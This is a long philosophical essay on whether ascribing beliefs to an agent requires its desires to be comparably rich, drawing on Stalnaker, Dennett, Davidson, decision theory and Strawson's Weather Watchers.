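# Proportionality between the complexity of beliefs and desires as a condition for ascribing belief

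## Belief, desire and the grounds for ascribing them

When people explain why someone did something, the states of mind they cite most often are belief and desire. A typical explanation is that a woman went to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was one there. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) introduce the subject with almost the same case in *Belief*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The explanation needs both the desire and the belief. If she had wanted a beer but thought the fridge was empty, she might have gone to the shop. She would have stayed on the sofa if she had known about the beer but didn't want a drink.

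Some philosophers conclude that neither belief nor desire can be explained without mentioning the other. If they are right, there may be a limit on how much belief an observer can ascribe to a creature that wants very little. The proportionality condition is one such limit. It holds that ascribing beliefs of a given richness is justified only if the agent's desires are roughly as rich. Richness here means how many distinctions a set of beliefs or desires draws, over how many subjects and how finely. The weaker dependence claim is that an agent has beliefs only if it has some desires, however few.

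### Content and direction of fit

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be the case. The word does not imply faith or doubt, and it covers ordinary convictions, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples in *Belief* (2006) that one has a head and that a coffee mug is on the desk. What someone believes is the content of the belief. On the usual view, a content is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses and can be true or false. People can have different attitudes to the same content. One person may believe that there is beer in the fridge, while her flatmate, who is trying to give up drinking, fears that there is.

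Desires have contents, as beliefs do, although people often speak as if a desire were simply for an object, as in "she wants a beer." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) considers a woman who wants tea and lists several states of affairs that might satisfy her: having a cup or drinking one, soon or some day. If only drinking a cup soon would satisfy her, that is what she wants. Even this description may be incomplete, since she could fairly complain if the tea were stale or laced with arsenic. So the content of a desire, like that of a belief, can be more or less specific, and it is not always obvious how specific it is.

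Beliefs should match the world, whereas people aim to change the world to match their desires. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. In the standard illustration, from Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list is like a desire because, if the purchases don't match it, the man has made the mistake. The detective's record is like a belief because, if it doesn't match the purchases, the mistake is in the record.

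Michael Smith later tried to explain the metaphor of direction of fit by the different causal roles of belief and desire. A belief that P tends to vanish when its holder has a perception that not-P, while a desire that P tends to survive and to move its holder to bring P about. Someone who opens the fridge and sees bare shelves stops believing that there is beer in it but still wants one. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, doubt that this can define either state. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan who genuinely wanted a team to win stops wanting it once the team starts losing. The account could handle the driver's case by requiring that the driver accept the perception as accurate, but that acceptance is itself a belief, so the account would be circular.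 Direction of fit is still a good guide to telling beliefs from desires in ordinary cases, but it does not provide a definition of belief that avoids relying on the concept of belief.

### Final and derived desires

She also wants to get off the sofa, but only because the beer is in the kitchen. A final desire, more usually called "intrinsic", is a desire for something for its own sake. Pleasure is the standard example. A derived desire, more usually called "instrumental", is a desire for something as a means, produced by a final desire together with beliefs. A desire can be both final and derived. For example, a father may want his child to do well for the child's sake and also because worry would keep him awake.

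How derived desires arise is fairly uncontroversial. Someone who wants Q and works out that P would make Q more likely comes to want P. If she is rational, her desire for P is stronger the more she wants Q and the more useful P looks. The origin of final desires is much more disputed. In an agent with many beliefs, one final desire can produce many derived ones. For example, someone who wants a beer and has beliefs about her flatmate's habits and the shop's closing time comes to have desires about both. Anyone measuring how rich an agent's desires are has to decide whether to count these derived desires.

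### Four families of theory

What would show that she really believes there is beer in the fridge? Philosophers' answers fall into four overlapping families.

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role among inputs, other states and behaviour. In the same way, something counts as a hard drive if it does the right job for the computer, whether it is plastic or steel and whether it works by magnetic tape or lasers. Someone who sees bottles of beer in the fridge in good light will typically believe they are there, as will someone who infers it from her flatmate's shopping trip. She will then say there is beer if asked, and if she wants one and has no stronger contrary desire, she will intend to open the fridge door. A functionalist therefore looks for evidence of belief in both the causes and the effects of the state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, many philosophers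 endorse functionalism about belief without spelling out the role, which leaves it vague how much of the role a system must fill.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe or desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions. In a blog post, *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the example of someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. She will tend to go there if she wants one, and will tend to feel surprise if she finds none. Earlier dispositionalists counted only dispositions to outward behaviour, but Schwitzgebel adds dispositions to have experiences and to draw inferences. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, he compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert is just acting, feeling and thinking as extraverts do, whatever the structure of the brain that produces this.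 On the dispositionalist view, the evidence for a belief is what a system does and would do over a wide range of situations. Schwitzgebel also includes what the system would feel, so for him something with no conscious experience could be at best a borderline believer.

According to interpretationists, a system has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. In Daniel Dennett's version, a system is a believer if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well, and better than physics or knowledge of its design does. For example, Heddy boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on provisions. These acts form a pattern once an observer supposes that she believes a hurricane may be coming and wants to come through it safely. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of a speaker's language, a thought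 experiment known as radical interpretation. In both versions, the evidence is public behaviour in its setting. Both men accepted that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes do equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct.

Representationalists hold that a belief is an inner representation with the right content and the right role. For example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, stores this, and recalls it days later while watching a video about molluscs. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Schwitzgebel, who opposes representationalism, grants that it is probably the dominant view. Its supporters treat behaviour as a symptom of belief. For them, the decisive evidence is whether the system has such an inner representation and uses it to draw inferences and work out how to get what it wants. Fred Dretske illustrated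 what belief requires with certain marine bacteria, whose internal magnets steer them down into deeper water, away from oxygen that is toxic to them. The magnets represent a direction, but Dretske denied that the bacteria have full beliefs, because he thought belief requires an integrated set of such representational systems, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour. He regarded the question of exactly how rich the set must be as one of terminology.

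On the most widely held theory of desire, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to get it. *Desire* (Pettit 1998) describes an account of this general type, which identifies desire by its role alongside belief rather than by any particular feeling. Other philosophers tie desire to pleasure, to things seeming good, or to the brain's reward-based learning. On the reward-based theory, a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires if it could represent things and learn in the right way. Whether an agent is poor in desires may therefore depend on which theory is used.

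### Stalnaker's paired definitions

Desire turns up somewhere in all four accounts of belief, although some philosophers deny that the tie is essential. Robert Stalnaker made it explicit in *Inquiry* (1984), where he called belief and desire "correlative dispositional states". Two later discussions quote his definitions in full: Stanley, in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, a paper on whether artificial systems can fare well or badly. Lightly reworded, they are:

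- An agent *desires* that P if it has a disposition to act in ways that would tend to make P true, supposing its beliefs, whatever they may be, were true.
- An agent *believes* that P if it has a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires, whatever they may be, supposing P and its other beliefs were true.

The fridge example shows why each definition has to mention the other state. Suppose the woman's flatmate has already poured the beer away. Walking to the fridge will not get her a beer, so if desiring something were simply being disposed to do what brings it about, her walk would be no sign that she wanted one. Under the first definition, the walk is a sign of that desire because it would succeed in a world where her beliefs were true, with beer on the shelf and a door that opens when she pulls it.

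She and the flatmate both believe there is beer in the fridge, but she heads for the kitchen and the flatmate keeps well away from it, so no single movement goes with the belief. Both, however, act in ways that would serve their own desires if the beer were there. Roderick Chisholm objected to the older dispositionalists that what a belief leads people to do depends on what they want. In the usual example, believing that it is raining leads people to take an umbrella only if they mind getting wet. Stalnaker's second definition takes this dependence into account. Because action depends on both belief and desire, her walk alone does not reveal her state of mind. Wanting milk and believing there is milk in the fridge would have sent her the same way.

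Defining belief and desire one at a time would be circular, because each definition would refer to the other state. Functionalists usually avoid this with a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey and David Lewis. They write down all the generalisations that link inputs, beliefs, desires and behaviour, replace the mental words with variables, and define belief and desire simultaneously as the states that together fit the resulting pattern.

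Pettit (1998), in *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory*, sets out a version of Stalnaker's idea that covers everything an agent believes. Let B be the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, in which the agent's behaviour would best satisfy its desires. The agent believes that P exactly when P is true in every world in B. If an agent believes there is beer in the fridge, every world in B has beer in the fridge, though the worlds may differ about the weather in Lima. On this view, every agent believes that 2 + 2 = 4, because it is true in every possible world. Every agent also believes the rest of mathematics and all the consequences of its other beliefs. Stanley finds this shockingly at odds with common sense. The view also affects any count of beliefs, because it treats two beliefs as distinct only if some possible world makes one true and the other false.

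Stalnaker's theory combines the paired definitions with a causal condition. Someone who believes that P is in a state that, under optimal conditions, she would be in only if P, and because of P or something that entails it. A tree's rings indicate its age in much the same way, but the tree has no beliefs, because nothing connects its rings with action by way of desire. For Stalnaker, causal links with the world give beliefs their definite content, and the link through desire to action makes them beliefs rather than some other kind of representation. If this is right, desire could be necessary for belief without having to match it in detail. The dependence claim would then fit his theory more easily than the proportionality condition does.

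### Having a belief and being justified in ascribing one

Stalnaker's definitions concern what it is to have a belief, which is a separate question from when an observer is justified in ascribing one. Either can be true without the other. A Muscovite in 1937 may believe that Stalin's purges are wrong and tell nobody, so the neighbours have no grounds for ascribing the belief. An actor in rehearsal may stride to a fridge as if expecting a beer, and someone who walks in could reasonably ascribe the belief that there is beer inside, even though the actor does not hold it.

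Theories of belief differ on how large the gap can be between having a belief and an observer's having grounds to ascribe it. For a representationalist the gap may be wide, since behaviour is only indirect evidence of internal states. For a dispositionalist the complete set of dispositions settles what someone believes, but an observer sees only a sample of them. The gap is smallest for interpretationists. Davidson held that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn, though actual observers are not fully informed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also distinguish a stronger interpretationism, on which believing consists in being interpretable as a believer, from a weaker one, on which the two merely always go together.

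Pettit assumes that any serious conception of belief has a behavioural side, because people would rightly hesitate to ascribe a belief that P to someone with no disposition to act as if P. He thus draws a conclusion about belief from a premise about ascription. That inference may be good if the cases in which competent speakers withhold a word are a guide to what the word means, but a representationalist can reject it.

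The proportionality condition is a claim about when ascribing a belief is justified, but its supporters would like to derive it from theories of what belief is. To do that, they need a further premise about evidence, for instance that an observer can learn what an agent believes only from actions that the agent's desires prompt. That premise would be false for an observer who could read representations directly off a brain or a program, because that observer would have another source of evidence.

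## What the proportionality condition says

Under the proportionality condition, an observer is justified in ascribing beliefs of a given richness to an agent only if the agent's desires are roughly as rich. The condition would be most useful for animals, infants, computers and robots, which Dennett (1981) lists in *True Believers* among the cases where ascribing belief is open to argument. If such an agent seemed to want very little, the observer would have a reason to ascribe few beliefs to it.

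No philosopher appears to have stated the condition outright. It is reconstructed from how Stalnaker, Dennett and Davidson tie belief to desire. Stalnaker defined each state in terms of the other. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein) quotes his definitions to show that for interpretationists the two come as a "package deal". Dennett's observer looks for the beliefs and desires that together best predict what the agent does. Davidson wrote that "each interpretation and attribution of attitude is a move within a holistic theory" (quoted in Curry 2020, *Interpretivism and norms*).

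On all three accounts, an observer ascribes beliefs and desires together, but none of the accounts includes a rule for how much belief goes with how much desire. A supporter of the proportionality condition therefore needs a further premise. The most likely one is that a belief that serves none of an agent's desires doesn't affect what the agent does, so an observer has no grounds for ascribing it.

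Philosophers have proposed other conditions on belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a paper on language models, lists four: beliefs should be mostly true, fit together, occur across domains and help guide behaviour. The last is closest to proportionality, but a system might meet it with many beliefs and only one desire. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, objects to explaining a thermostat by its beliefs and desires because a single physical mechanism accounts for everything it does. His objection counts against ascribing either kind of state to the thermostat, however well the two match in complexity.

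### Versions of the condition

Imagine a lighthouse keeper who has memorised an encyclopedia. The only thing she wants for its own sake is for the lamp to stay lit. She can recite that Lima is the capital of Peru, but nothing about Peru affects the lamp.

On a constitutive version of the condition, the keeper does not believe that Lima is the capital of Peru, whatever information her brain has stored. On an evidential version, she may well believe it, but an observer who knows how little she wants is not justified in ascribing the belief to her. The constitutive version does not quite entail the evidential one, because observers can have misleading evidence. A visitor who reasonably mistook her for a keen traveller could be justified in ascribing a belief that she lacked.

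Interpretationism brings the two versions close together. Byrne's *Interpretivism* formulates the view as an a priori biconditional, on which someone believes that P if and only if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that belief to them. So if such an interpreter would not ascribe beliefs about Peru to the keeper, she has none. Byrne denies that the biconditional explains what beliefs consist in, because it gives no reason to treat one side as more basic and it takes the interpreter's own beliefs for granted. An interpretationist could therefore agree that the keeper has no beliefs about Peru without holding that she lacks them because of her lack of desires.

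In a comment on a post by pauldfr, Simon Goldstein defends a similar view by comparing psychology with geology. In his view, there are tectonic plates if and only if the best geological theory includes them, and an agent has beliefs and desires if and only if the best theory of its behaviour includes them. If he is right, a belief's absence from the best theory shows that the agent does not have it. Representationalists would reject that inference, so only the evidential version is likely to appeal to them. Functionalists could accept the constitutive version by making proportion part of the causal role that defines belief. They would need an argument for doing so because, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out, functionalism alone does not specify the role.

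Curry's work raises a doubt about whether "justified" means the same for every observer. He imagines a parishioner who questions the resurrection at bible study but never misses Mass. The deacon judges by what she says and concludes that she disbelieves it, while the priest judges by her part in church life and concludes that she believes it. Curry argues that both may be right, because each is using his own model of belief. By the same reasoning, two observers could disagree about the keeper because only one of them expects beliefs and desires to match in complexity, and neither need be mistaken.

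"Roughly as rich" is also ambiguous. On a one-way reading, an agent's beliefs must be no richer than its desires. A two-way reading adds that its desires must be no richer than its beliefs. Suppose a dog has preferences among five hundred smells but few beliefs beyond where its bowl is. It passes the one-way test and fails the two-way test. The one-way reading makes more sense as a limit on ascribing belief, and it is the one to assume where nothing else is specified. Stalnaker's definitions are symmetrical, which might seem to favour the two-way reading, but that reading would forbid an observer to ascribe even a few beliefs to the dog because it has too many preferences.

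What the condition rules out also depends on which desires count. The keeper believes that the oil is low, that the supply boat comes on Wednesdays and that the wick needs trimming. As a result, she wants the boat to be on time and wants a pair of scissors. If these derived desires count, each belief relevant to the lamp tends to produce a desire, so her beliefs and desires grow in complexity together. The condition then rules out little except idle beliefs, such as the one about Lima.

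Counting instrumental desires also risks counting the same thing twice. Cox (2020) discusses the widely accepted thesis, associated with Michael Smith, that an instrumental desire is at least partly constituted by the desire and the means-end belief that explain it. If so, the keeper's desire for scissors consists partly in her belief that scissors will trim the wick, and an observer who counts it on the desire side is also counting some of her beliefs there. Counting only final desires avoids this and makes the condition much more demanding. The condition is then also harder to defend, because the keeper's one final desire already seems to give her a use for beliefs about oil, boats and weather. Decision theory offers a way to test whether that desire does give her a use for them.

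### Measuring richness

Counting the sentences an agent accepts is a poor way to measure its beliefs. Anyone who believes that it is raining and that it is Tuesday also believes that it is raining on a Tuesday, and it is unclear whether that makes two beliefs or three. Desires are no easier to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the objection that if any disposition to act counted as a desire, a woman with a stutter would desire to stutter. By the same standard, every tic would make an agent's desires more complex.

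It is better to count the distinctions that an agent's beliefs and desires draw, and there are at least four ways to do so:

- *Number of states*: how many possible situations the beliefs or desires tell apart.
- *Independent subjects*: how many separate matters they concern, where settling one leaves the others open.
- *Fineness of grain*: how many values they distinguish within a subject.
- *Shortest description*: how long the briefest complete statement of them would be.

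The number of subjects an agent has opinions on can be very different from the number of possibilities those opinions distinguish. For example, someone with an opinion about whether each square of an Othello board is black, white or blank has opinions on 64 subjects, but those opinions distinguish 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, arrangements of the board.

Imagine a bird whose only beliefs are about ten holes in a tree. For each hole, it believes either that the hole is stocked with seeds or that it is empty. The holes it thinks are stocked follow no pattern. The only thing the bird wants for its own sake is to eat as many seeds as possible over the winter, and the total could be anything from 0 to 1,023.

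| Measure | Beliefs | Final desire | Richer side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 1,024 | 1,024 | Neither |
| Independent subjects | 10 | 1 | Beliefs |
| Fineness of grain | 2 values per hole | 1,024 values | Desire |
| Shortest description | Ten separate answers | One short rule | Beliefs |

The bird meets the one-way condition if richness is measured by number of states or fineness of grain, but not if it is measured by number of subjects or length of the shortest description. If derived desires were counted, the bird would also meet the condition on number of subjects, because it wants to visit some holes and not others, which gives its desires ten subjects.

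The two sides have the same number of states because the number of states for independent subjects is the product of the number of values each can take. Ten holes with two values each give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states, the same as a single total with 1,024 values. This measure therefore lets fine distinctions about one subject make up for many subjects on the other side, and it is hard to see why it should. A bird that cares about the exact number of seeds does not obviously have any use for beliefs about ten different subjects.

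Description length behaves differently because it depends on whether there is a pattern. Specifying an arbitrary ranking of 1,024 outcomes would take about 8,770 yes-or-no answers, but the bird's ranking needs only the rule "more is better". Likewise, if the bird came to think that every hole was stocked, one short sentence would describe all its beliefs, although it could still tell the same 1,024 situations apart. The length also depends on the language of the description, and for an agent this simple, the choice of language could determine whether its beliefs or its desires take longer to describe.

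Credences complicate matters further. Suppose the bird gave each hole a separate probability of being stocked, in steps of one tenth. It would have eleven possible credences for each hole and about 26 billion possible combinations, but there would still be only 1,024 possible arrangements of stocked and empty holes. An observer would have to decide whether to count the possible combinations of credences or the arrangements they are about.

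None of the four measures depends on what the beliefs are about, either. If the bird had beliefs about ten things unrelated to seeds instead of the ten holes, every figure in the table would stay the same, even though the bird could no longer use its beliefs to get what it wants.

### What "roughly" can mean

Beliefs distinguish ways the world may be, and desires rank outcomes as better or worse. Even if there are 1,024 distinguished ways and 1,024 ranked outcomes, the two counts may not measure the same thing. The condition may still make sense without a common unit, and there are several ways to supply one.

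An observer could reserve judgement except in extreme cases, such as the keeper's. Her beliefs cover thousands of subjects, distinguish a vast number of situations and would take volumes to write out. They are also more fine-grained than her final desire, since an encyclopedia gives dates and populations while a lamp is only lit or unlit. Her beliefs are therefore richer than her desire on every measure, so the lack of a common unit does not matter. The measures give conflicting results for the bird, so the observer would reserve judgement. This reading is usable, but it does not settle the question for most ordinary animals.

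Another option is to compare agents. A doctor can judge that a patient is heavy for her height without converting kilograms into centimetres, because she knows what other people of that height weigh. Similarly, an observer might know how much agents with a given range of beliefs usually want. The observer would need a reference group of agents whose beliefs and desires were already known, in practice humans and perhaps some familiar animals. An agent that departed from their pattern would be unusual, but it would take a further argument to show that it lacked the beliefs.

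The choice of measure might also depend on the observer's purpose. *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter on how people describe one another's beliefs, points out that many judgements of similarity work this way; the Soviet Union, for example, was more like Canada in climate but more like Cuba in politics. Someone guessing where the bird will fly next might care about the number of subjects, while someone studying its appetite might care about fineness of grain. "Roughly as rich" would then have no fixed meaning, though it could have a clear one in a given conversation.

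Finally, an observer could skip the totals and check whether each belief bears on something the agent wants. This avoids the problem of units and picks out the idle beliefs that the four measures miss. But it tests relevance, and an agent could pass with very few desires. The bird passes because all ten of its beliefs bear on its one desire, for seeds, and it would still pass if it had beliefs about a hundred more holes. Anyone who wants a proportionality condition has to explain why relevance is not enough.

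### Neighbouring claims

The keeper fails the condition when only final desires count, but she meets several other requirements that are easy to confuse with it. One is the dependence claim, that an agent has beliefs only if it has some desires. She meets this requirement because she wants the lamp to stay lit. An agent with a single trivial belief and no desires would violate the dependence claim, but its beliefs and desires might still count as roughly equal in complexity.

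Holism about belief is the view that having one belief requires having many others, and the keeper has many. *A Content Theory of Belief* illustrates this dependence with Mrs. T, who gradually loses her memory. Before her illness she believed that President McKinley was assassinated, and late in the illness she did not. The chapter identifies no point at which the belief ended, and describes it as becoming less and less the belief that McKinley was assassinated. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett describes what Dennett's approach would ascribe to a thermostat: a perception that the room is below 65 degrees, a want for it to be at 65, and a thought that closing the switch will warm it. The ascription includes very little on either the belief or the desire side, so the two are in proportion, but holists would say there is too little for belief.

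Gareth Evans's generality constraint requires thinkers to be able to recombine the concepts in their thoughts. Someone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is hungry must also be able to think that Anna is hungry and that Ben is tall. A creature might be able to think "the hawk is near" and "the berry is ripe" but not "the berry is near". If it wants hawks to stay away and berries to ripen, its desires match its beliefs in complexity, but it violates the constraint.

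The constraint doesn't support proportionality, because the proportionality condition is about the desires an agent actually has, not those she could have. The same concepts occur in both beliefs and desires, so anyone with rich beliefs has the concepts needed for rich desires. As *A Content Theory of Belief* notes, a person's concept of water is part of both the belief that water is H₂O and the desire for a glass of water. But a person can have the concepts for a desire without having the desire. The keeper has every concept she would need to want to see Lima, but she doesn't want to see it.

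A demand for rationality concerns how well an agent's attitudes fit together. According to Curry, Davidson thought that the right interpretation is the one that makes an agent most intelligible as a rational being, while Dennett assumed rationality because predictions depend on it. The keeper may be perfectly rational, with consistent beliefs and a sensible plan for the oil. A man with wide interests and equally wide knowledge, by contrast, might prefer Rome to Paris, Paris to Oslo and Oslo to Rome. His beliefs and desires are both rich, but his preferences are circular.

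Some philosophers hold that only a conscious being can have beliefs. The keeper is conscious, so she meets that requirement too. Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body that might not meet it. The body has no brain and is controlled from Mars by a computer that stores what a typical human would do in every situation. An observer would find signs of human beliefs and desires in the usual proportion, even if the body felt nothing. Peacocke thought that it had no beliefs or desires. Byrne finds this verdict debatable and suspects that the distance to Mars is misleading. Byrne argues that if the computer were small enough to fit inside the skull, people should reach the same conclusion about the body's mental life.

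## Whether belief needs any desire at all

Suppose the lighthouse keeper stops caring about the lamp and no other interest takes its place, so that she wants nothing at all. According to the dependence claim, she then has no beliefs either, whether about Peru or about the oil. This is surprising, because losing interest in a lamp hardly seems a way of forgetting what the capital of Peru is. Yet the claim appears to follow from premises that many philosophers accept:

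1. What makes a state a belief is its role, meaning what typically causes it and what it does.
2. Guiding action is part of that role.
3. Beliefs guide action only in combination with desires.
4. So an agent with no desires has no beliefs.

Two people might picture the same frozen pond with thin ice, one because she believes the ice is thin and the other because she is making up a story. The believer walks round the pond, while the storyteller may walk straight across. It is natural to think that only the first is a believer because of this difference in how the picture affects their actions. On Ruth Barcan Marcus's definition, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, someone believes that S just in case she is disposed, given her desires, needs and surroundings, to act as if S were so. The umbrella example shows why the definition has to mention desires.

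Decision theory gives a precise version of the premise that beliefs need desires in order to guide action. In the standard theory, the value an agent places on a bet is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by her credences, or degrees of belief. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, uses a bet that pays $1 if p is true and nothing otherwise. The agent's credence in p then equals

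(value of the bet − value of $0) ÷ (value of $1 − value of $0).

If an agent values a bet at two thirds of the way from getting nothing to getting a dollar, her credence that she will win is 2/3. An agent who doesn't care about money values the bet, the dollar and getting nothing equally, so the formula for her credence becomes zero divided by zero and her credence could be anything. Elliott points out that most decision theories have the same feature for desires in general. An agent who ranks no outcome above any other has no reason to choose one action over another, however sure she is of the facts.

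Whether the argument works depends on what "guiding action" means. Perhaps a belief need only be something that would guide action if the agent had a relevant desire. In that case the keeper still has her beliefs, since she would book a flight to Lima if she came to want to see Peru's capital. The conclusion follows only if a belief must affect what the agent is disposed to do given the desires she has now.

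Stalnaker's definition of belief is strict in this way, at least in Pettit's version. On that version, an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds where her behaviour would best satisfy her desires. If the keeper wants nothing, her behaviour satisfies her desires equally well in every possible world, so she believes only what is true in all of them. She believes that 2 + 2 = 4, but not that Lima is the capital of Peru or that there is oil in the tank. A supporter of the dependence claim might welcome most of this, though it is odd that her only beliefs would be ones like those of arithmetic.

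The looser reading has the opposite problem of being too permissive. An encyclopedia would also guide action if someone gave it desires, limbs and a way to look things up. Anyone who prefers the looser reading has to say how much may be added.

### Inner representation and conscious experience

Some representationalists would reject the premise that a state is a belief because of its role. Jerry Fodor held that someone who believes that it is raining has an inner sentence with that meaning, stored in what philosophers often call the "belief box". On his theory, the symbols in such sentences get their meanings from causal connections with the world, so that a symbol means *horse* roughly because horses cause it. What a belief is about therefore does not depend on desire. But the same sentence could also occur in a wish for rain, and for Fodor the belief and the wish differ in the sentence's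 role. This role is how the mind uses the sentence, including how it combines with others to produce behaviour.

Hunter, in *The Nature of Believing*, holds that it is a mistake to treat believing as a form of representing or to treat beliefs as causes of what people do. If he is right, the argument can't start from a belief's causal role, but it could start from dispositions, as Marcus's definition does. Once the keeper wants nothing, she is no longer disposed to act as if Lima were the capital, whether or not beliefs are causes.

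Others think that consciousness matters instead. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines a machine with a round hole and a square one, which sorts discs from squares as they pass over it. When people sort shapes, it seems natural to call this a mental ability. Strawson declines to say the same of the machine because he takes it to have no experience, and he defines a mental being as one capable of experience. He calls this an intuition and offers no argument for it. Even if we accept this intuition, it makes experience necessary for belief but not sufficient. A creature that experienced only a faint hum would be a mental being in Strawson's sense, but it would presumably have no beliefs.

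*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2000) gives experience a more specific role, counting dispositions to feel towards belief alongside dispositions to think and behave. Without any desires, the keeper would still be surprised to read that Peru's capital was Cusco and infer that foreign ambassadors to Peru live in Lima. She would no longer be disposed to book the right flight or, perhaps, to correct a visitor's mistake. Schwitzgebel allows for borderline believers, so losing all desire would weaken the case for ascribing beliefs to her without clearly defeating it.

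Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that the felt dispositions are needed. They argue that if an advanced alien species made contact, people could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires while still unsure whether they were conscious. The example is persuasive about consciousness but less helpful about desire, because making contact suggests that the aliens want something.

### Beliefs that only take part in reasoning

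A representationalist who wants to allow belief without desire can still appeal to the role of belief, but leave action out of that role. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) define believing as a relation to a structured mental representation, and hold that this relation depends on the generalisations under which people acquire, store and change beliefs, none of which concern action. On this approach, there is a good case for calling a state a belief if perception produces it, it stays in memory, the thinker draws conclusions from it, and contrary evidence removes it, even if the thinker never moves.

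A defender of the argument might reply that suppositions take part in reasoning too. A mathematician who assumes there is a largest prime number, in order to refute the assumption, draws conclusions from it without believing it. But unlike a belief, her supposition is something she can adopt at will and keep while knowing it is false. So the two can be told apart without watching how she acts.

Removing motivation from reasoning altogether is harder. Any set of beliefs has endless consequences, and which of them a thinker works out depends largely on what she is curious or worried about. Some inference is automatic, as when someone sees a wet street and concludes that it has rained, so a creature without desires might still reason a little. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's generalisations about belief change also include cognitive dissonance. People who find that two of their beliefs clash in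 an unflattering way feel discomfort, and they often revise one of the beliefs to relieve it. A creature that didn't mind discomfort would not follow this pattern. It might still follow enough of the others to count as a believer, but the general approach doesn't specify how many are enough.

Dretske's theory requires desire earlier, when a belief is acquired. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he held that an inner state that indicates something about the world becomes a belief when learning gives it a role in controlling movement because of what it indicates. For example, when a rat learns to press a lever while a light is on, its inner sign of the light comes to trigger the pressing. Such learning depends on reward, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske holds that an animal's desires determine what rewards it. So although he treats beliefs as inner representations,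 a creature that had never wanted anything could not acquire one in this way. But a rat that permanently lost its appetite could keep its belief, because the inner sign would still have the history that made it one.

### Beliefs that move people without desire

A woman visits her sick uncle because she thinks she ought to, though she would much rather stay at home. John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon, among others, think that a judgement about what is good, or what there is reason to do, can lead to action without an earlier desire. If they are right, some beliefs guide action without desires, so the argument has a false premise.

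The usual reply is that the woman did want to visit her uncle, in the sense that she was disposed to do what she thought would get her there. An action-based theory of desire requires nothing more. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini allow for such cases when they describe an agent with Kantian moral desires, who acts out of duty and takes no pleasure in it. The reply preserves the premise but weakens the dependence claim, which now means only that a believer must have some state that moves it to act. This is probably the most defensible form of the claim, but it wouldn't satisfy Strawson, who ties desire more closely to pleasure.

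Some philosophers go further and say that wanting to visit the uncle just is believing that a visit would be good. This explains desire by belief, the reverse of the reduction that worries critics of the dependence claim. It doesn't make the dependence claim false, but the claim would then mean that no one has any beliefs unless some of them are about what is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that rats seem to want to get away from cats but don't seem to represent anything as good.

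David Lewis argued that reducing desires to beliefs about what is good conflicts with decision theory, because rational beliefs and rational desires respond differently to new information. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/2 that a party will take place and the same credence that it would be good, and treats the two as independent. If good outcomes have value 1 and others 0, her desire for the party has strength 1/2, which matches her credence that it would be good. She then learns that at least one of the two is true. This rules out the quarter of cases in which neither is, so her credence that the party would be good rises to 2/3. But in the theory Lewis used, the strength of her desire depends on how good she expects things to be if the party takes place. If it does, what she learned is already true, so it gives her no further information about whether the party would be good. Her desire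 therefore stays at 1/2 and no longer matches her credence.

Huw Price answered that a desire should match a conditional credence, in this case the credence that the party would be good given that it takes place. That credence also stays at 1/2. The dispute is still open, but its outcome doesn't affect the dependence claim, because a creature with no views about what is good and no other source of motivation is a test case on either theory.

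### The Weather Watchers

Strawson's best-known example is the Weather Watchers, intelligent beings who are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions. A Watcher may believe that clouds are coming and hope that they will pass over quickly. But the Watchers cannot move, speak or signal, and they are not even disposed to do these things. Strawson uses them to challenge what he calls neobehaviourism, the assumption that mental states are essentially connected to publicly observable behaviour. He defends the possibility of such beings against arguments that only a creature able to act could have a concept of space, a language or desires.

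The Watchers have plenty of desires, so they are not a counterexample to the dependence claim. Strawson can credit them with desires because he thinks desire consists in dispositions to feel pleasure and displeasure. A Watcher who wants sunshine, for example, is pleased when the sky seems to be clearing. If Watchers are possible, they count instead against the premise that guiding action is part of what makes a state a belief.

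A defender of the argument might say that the Watchers do have dispositions to act, because they would walk towards the sunshine if they had legs. Milligan's *Whimsical Desires* (2007) discusses a restriction that Strawson places on such replies, which is that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition may not include turning that thing into an agent. Without this restriction, a heap of the chemicals that make up Milligan's body would share his disposition to applaud at the end of Wagner's *Tristan und Isolde*, since it too would applaud if someone organised it in the right way. Unlike the Watchers, who have never had anything to try with, a paralysed person is still an agent, Milligan thinks, and would still try to move.

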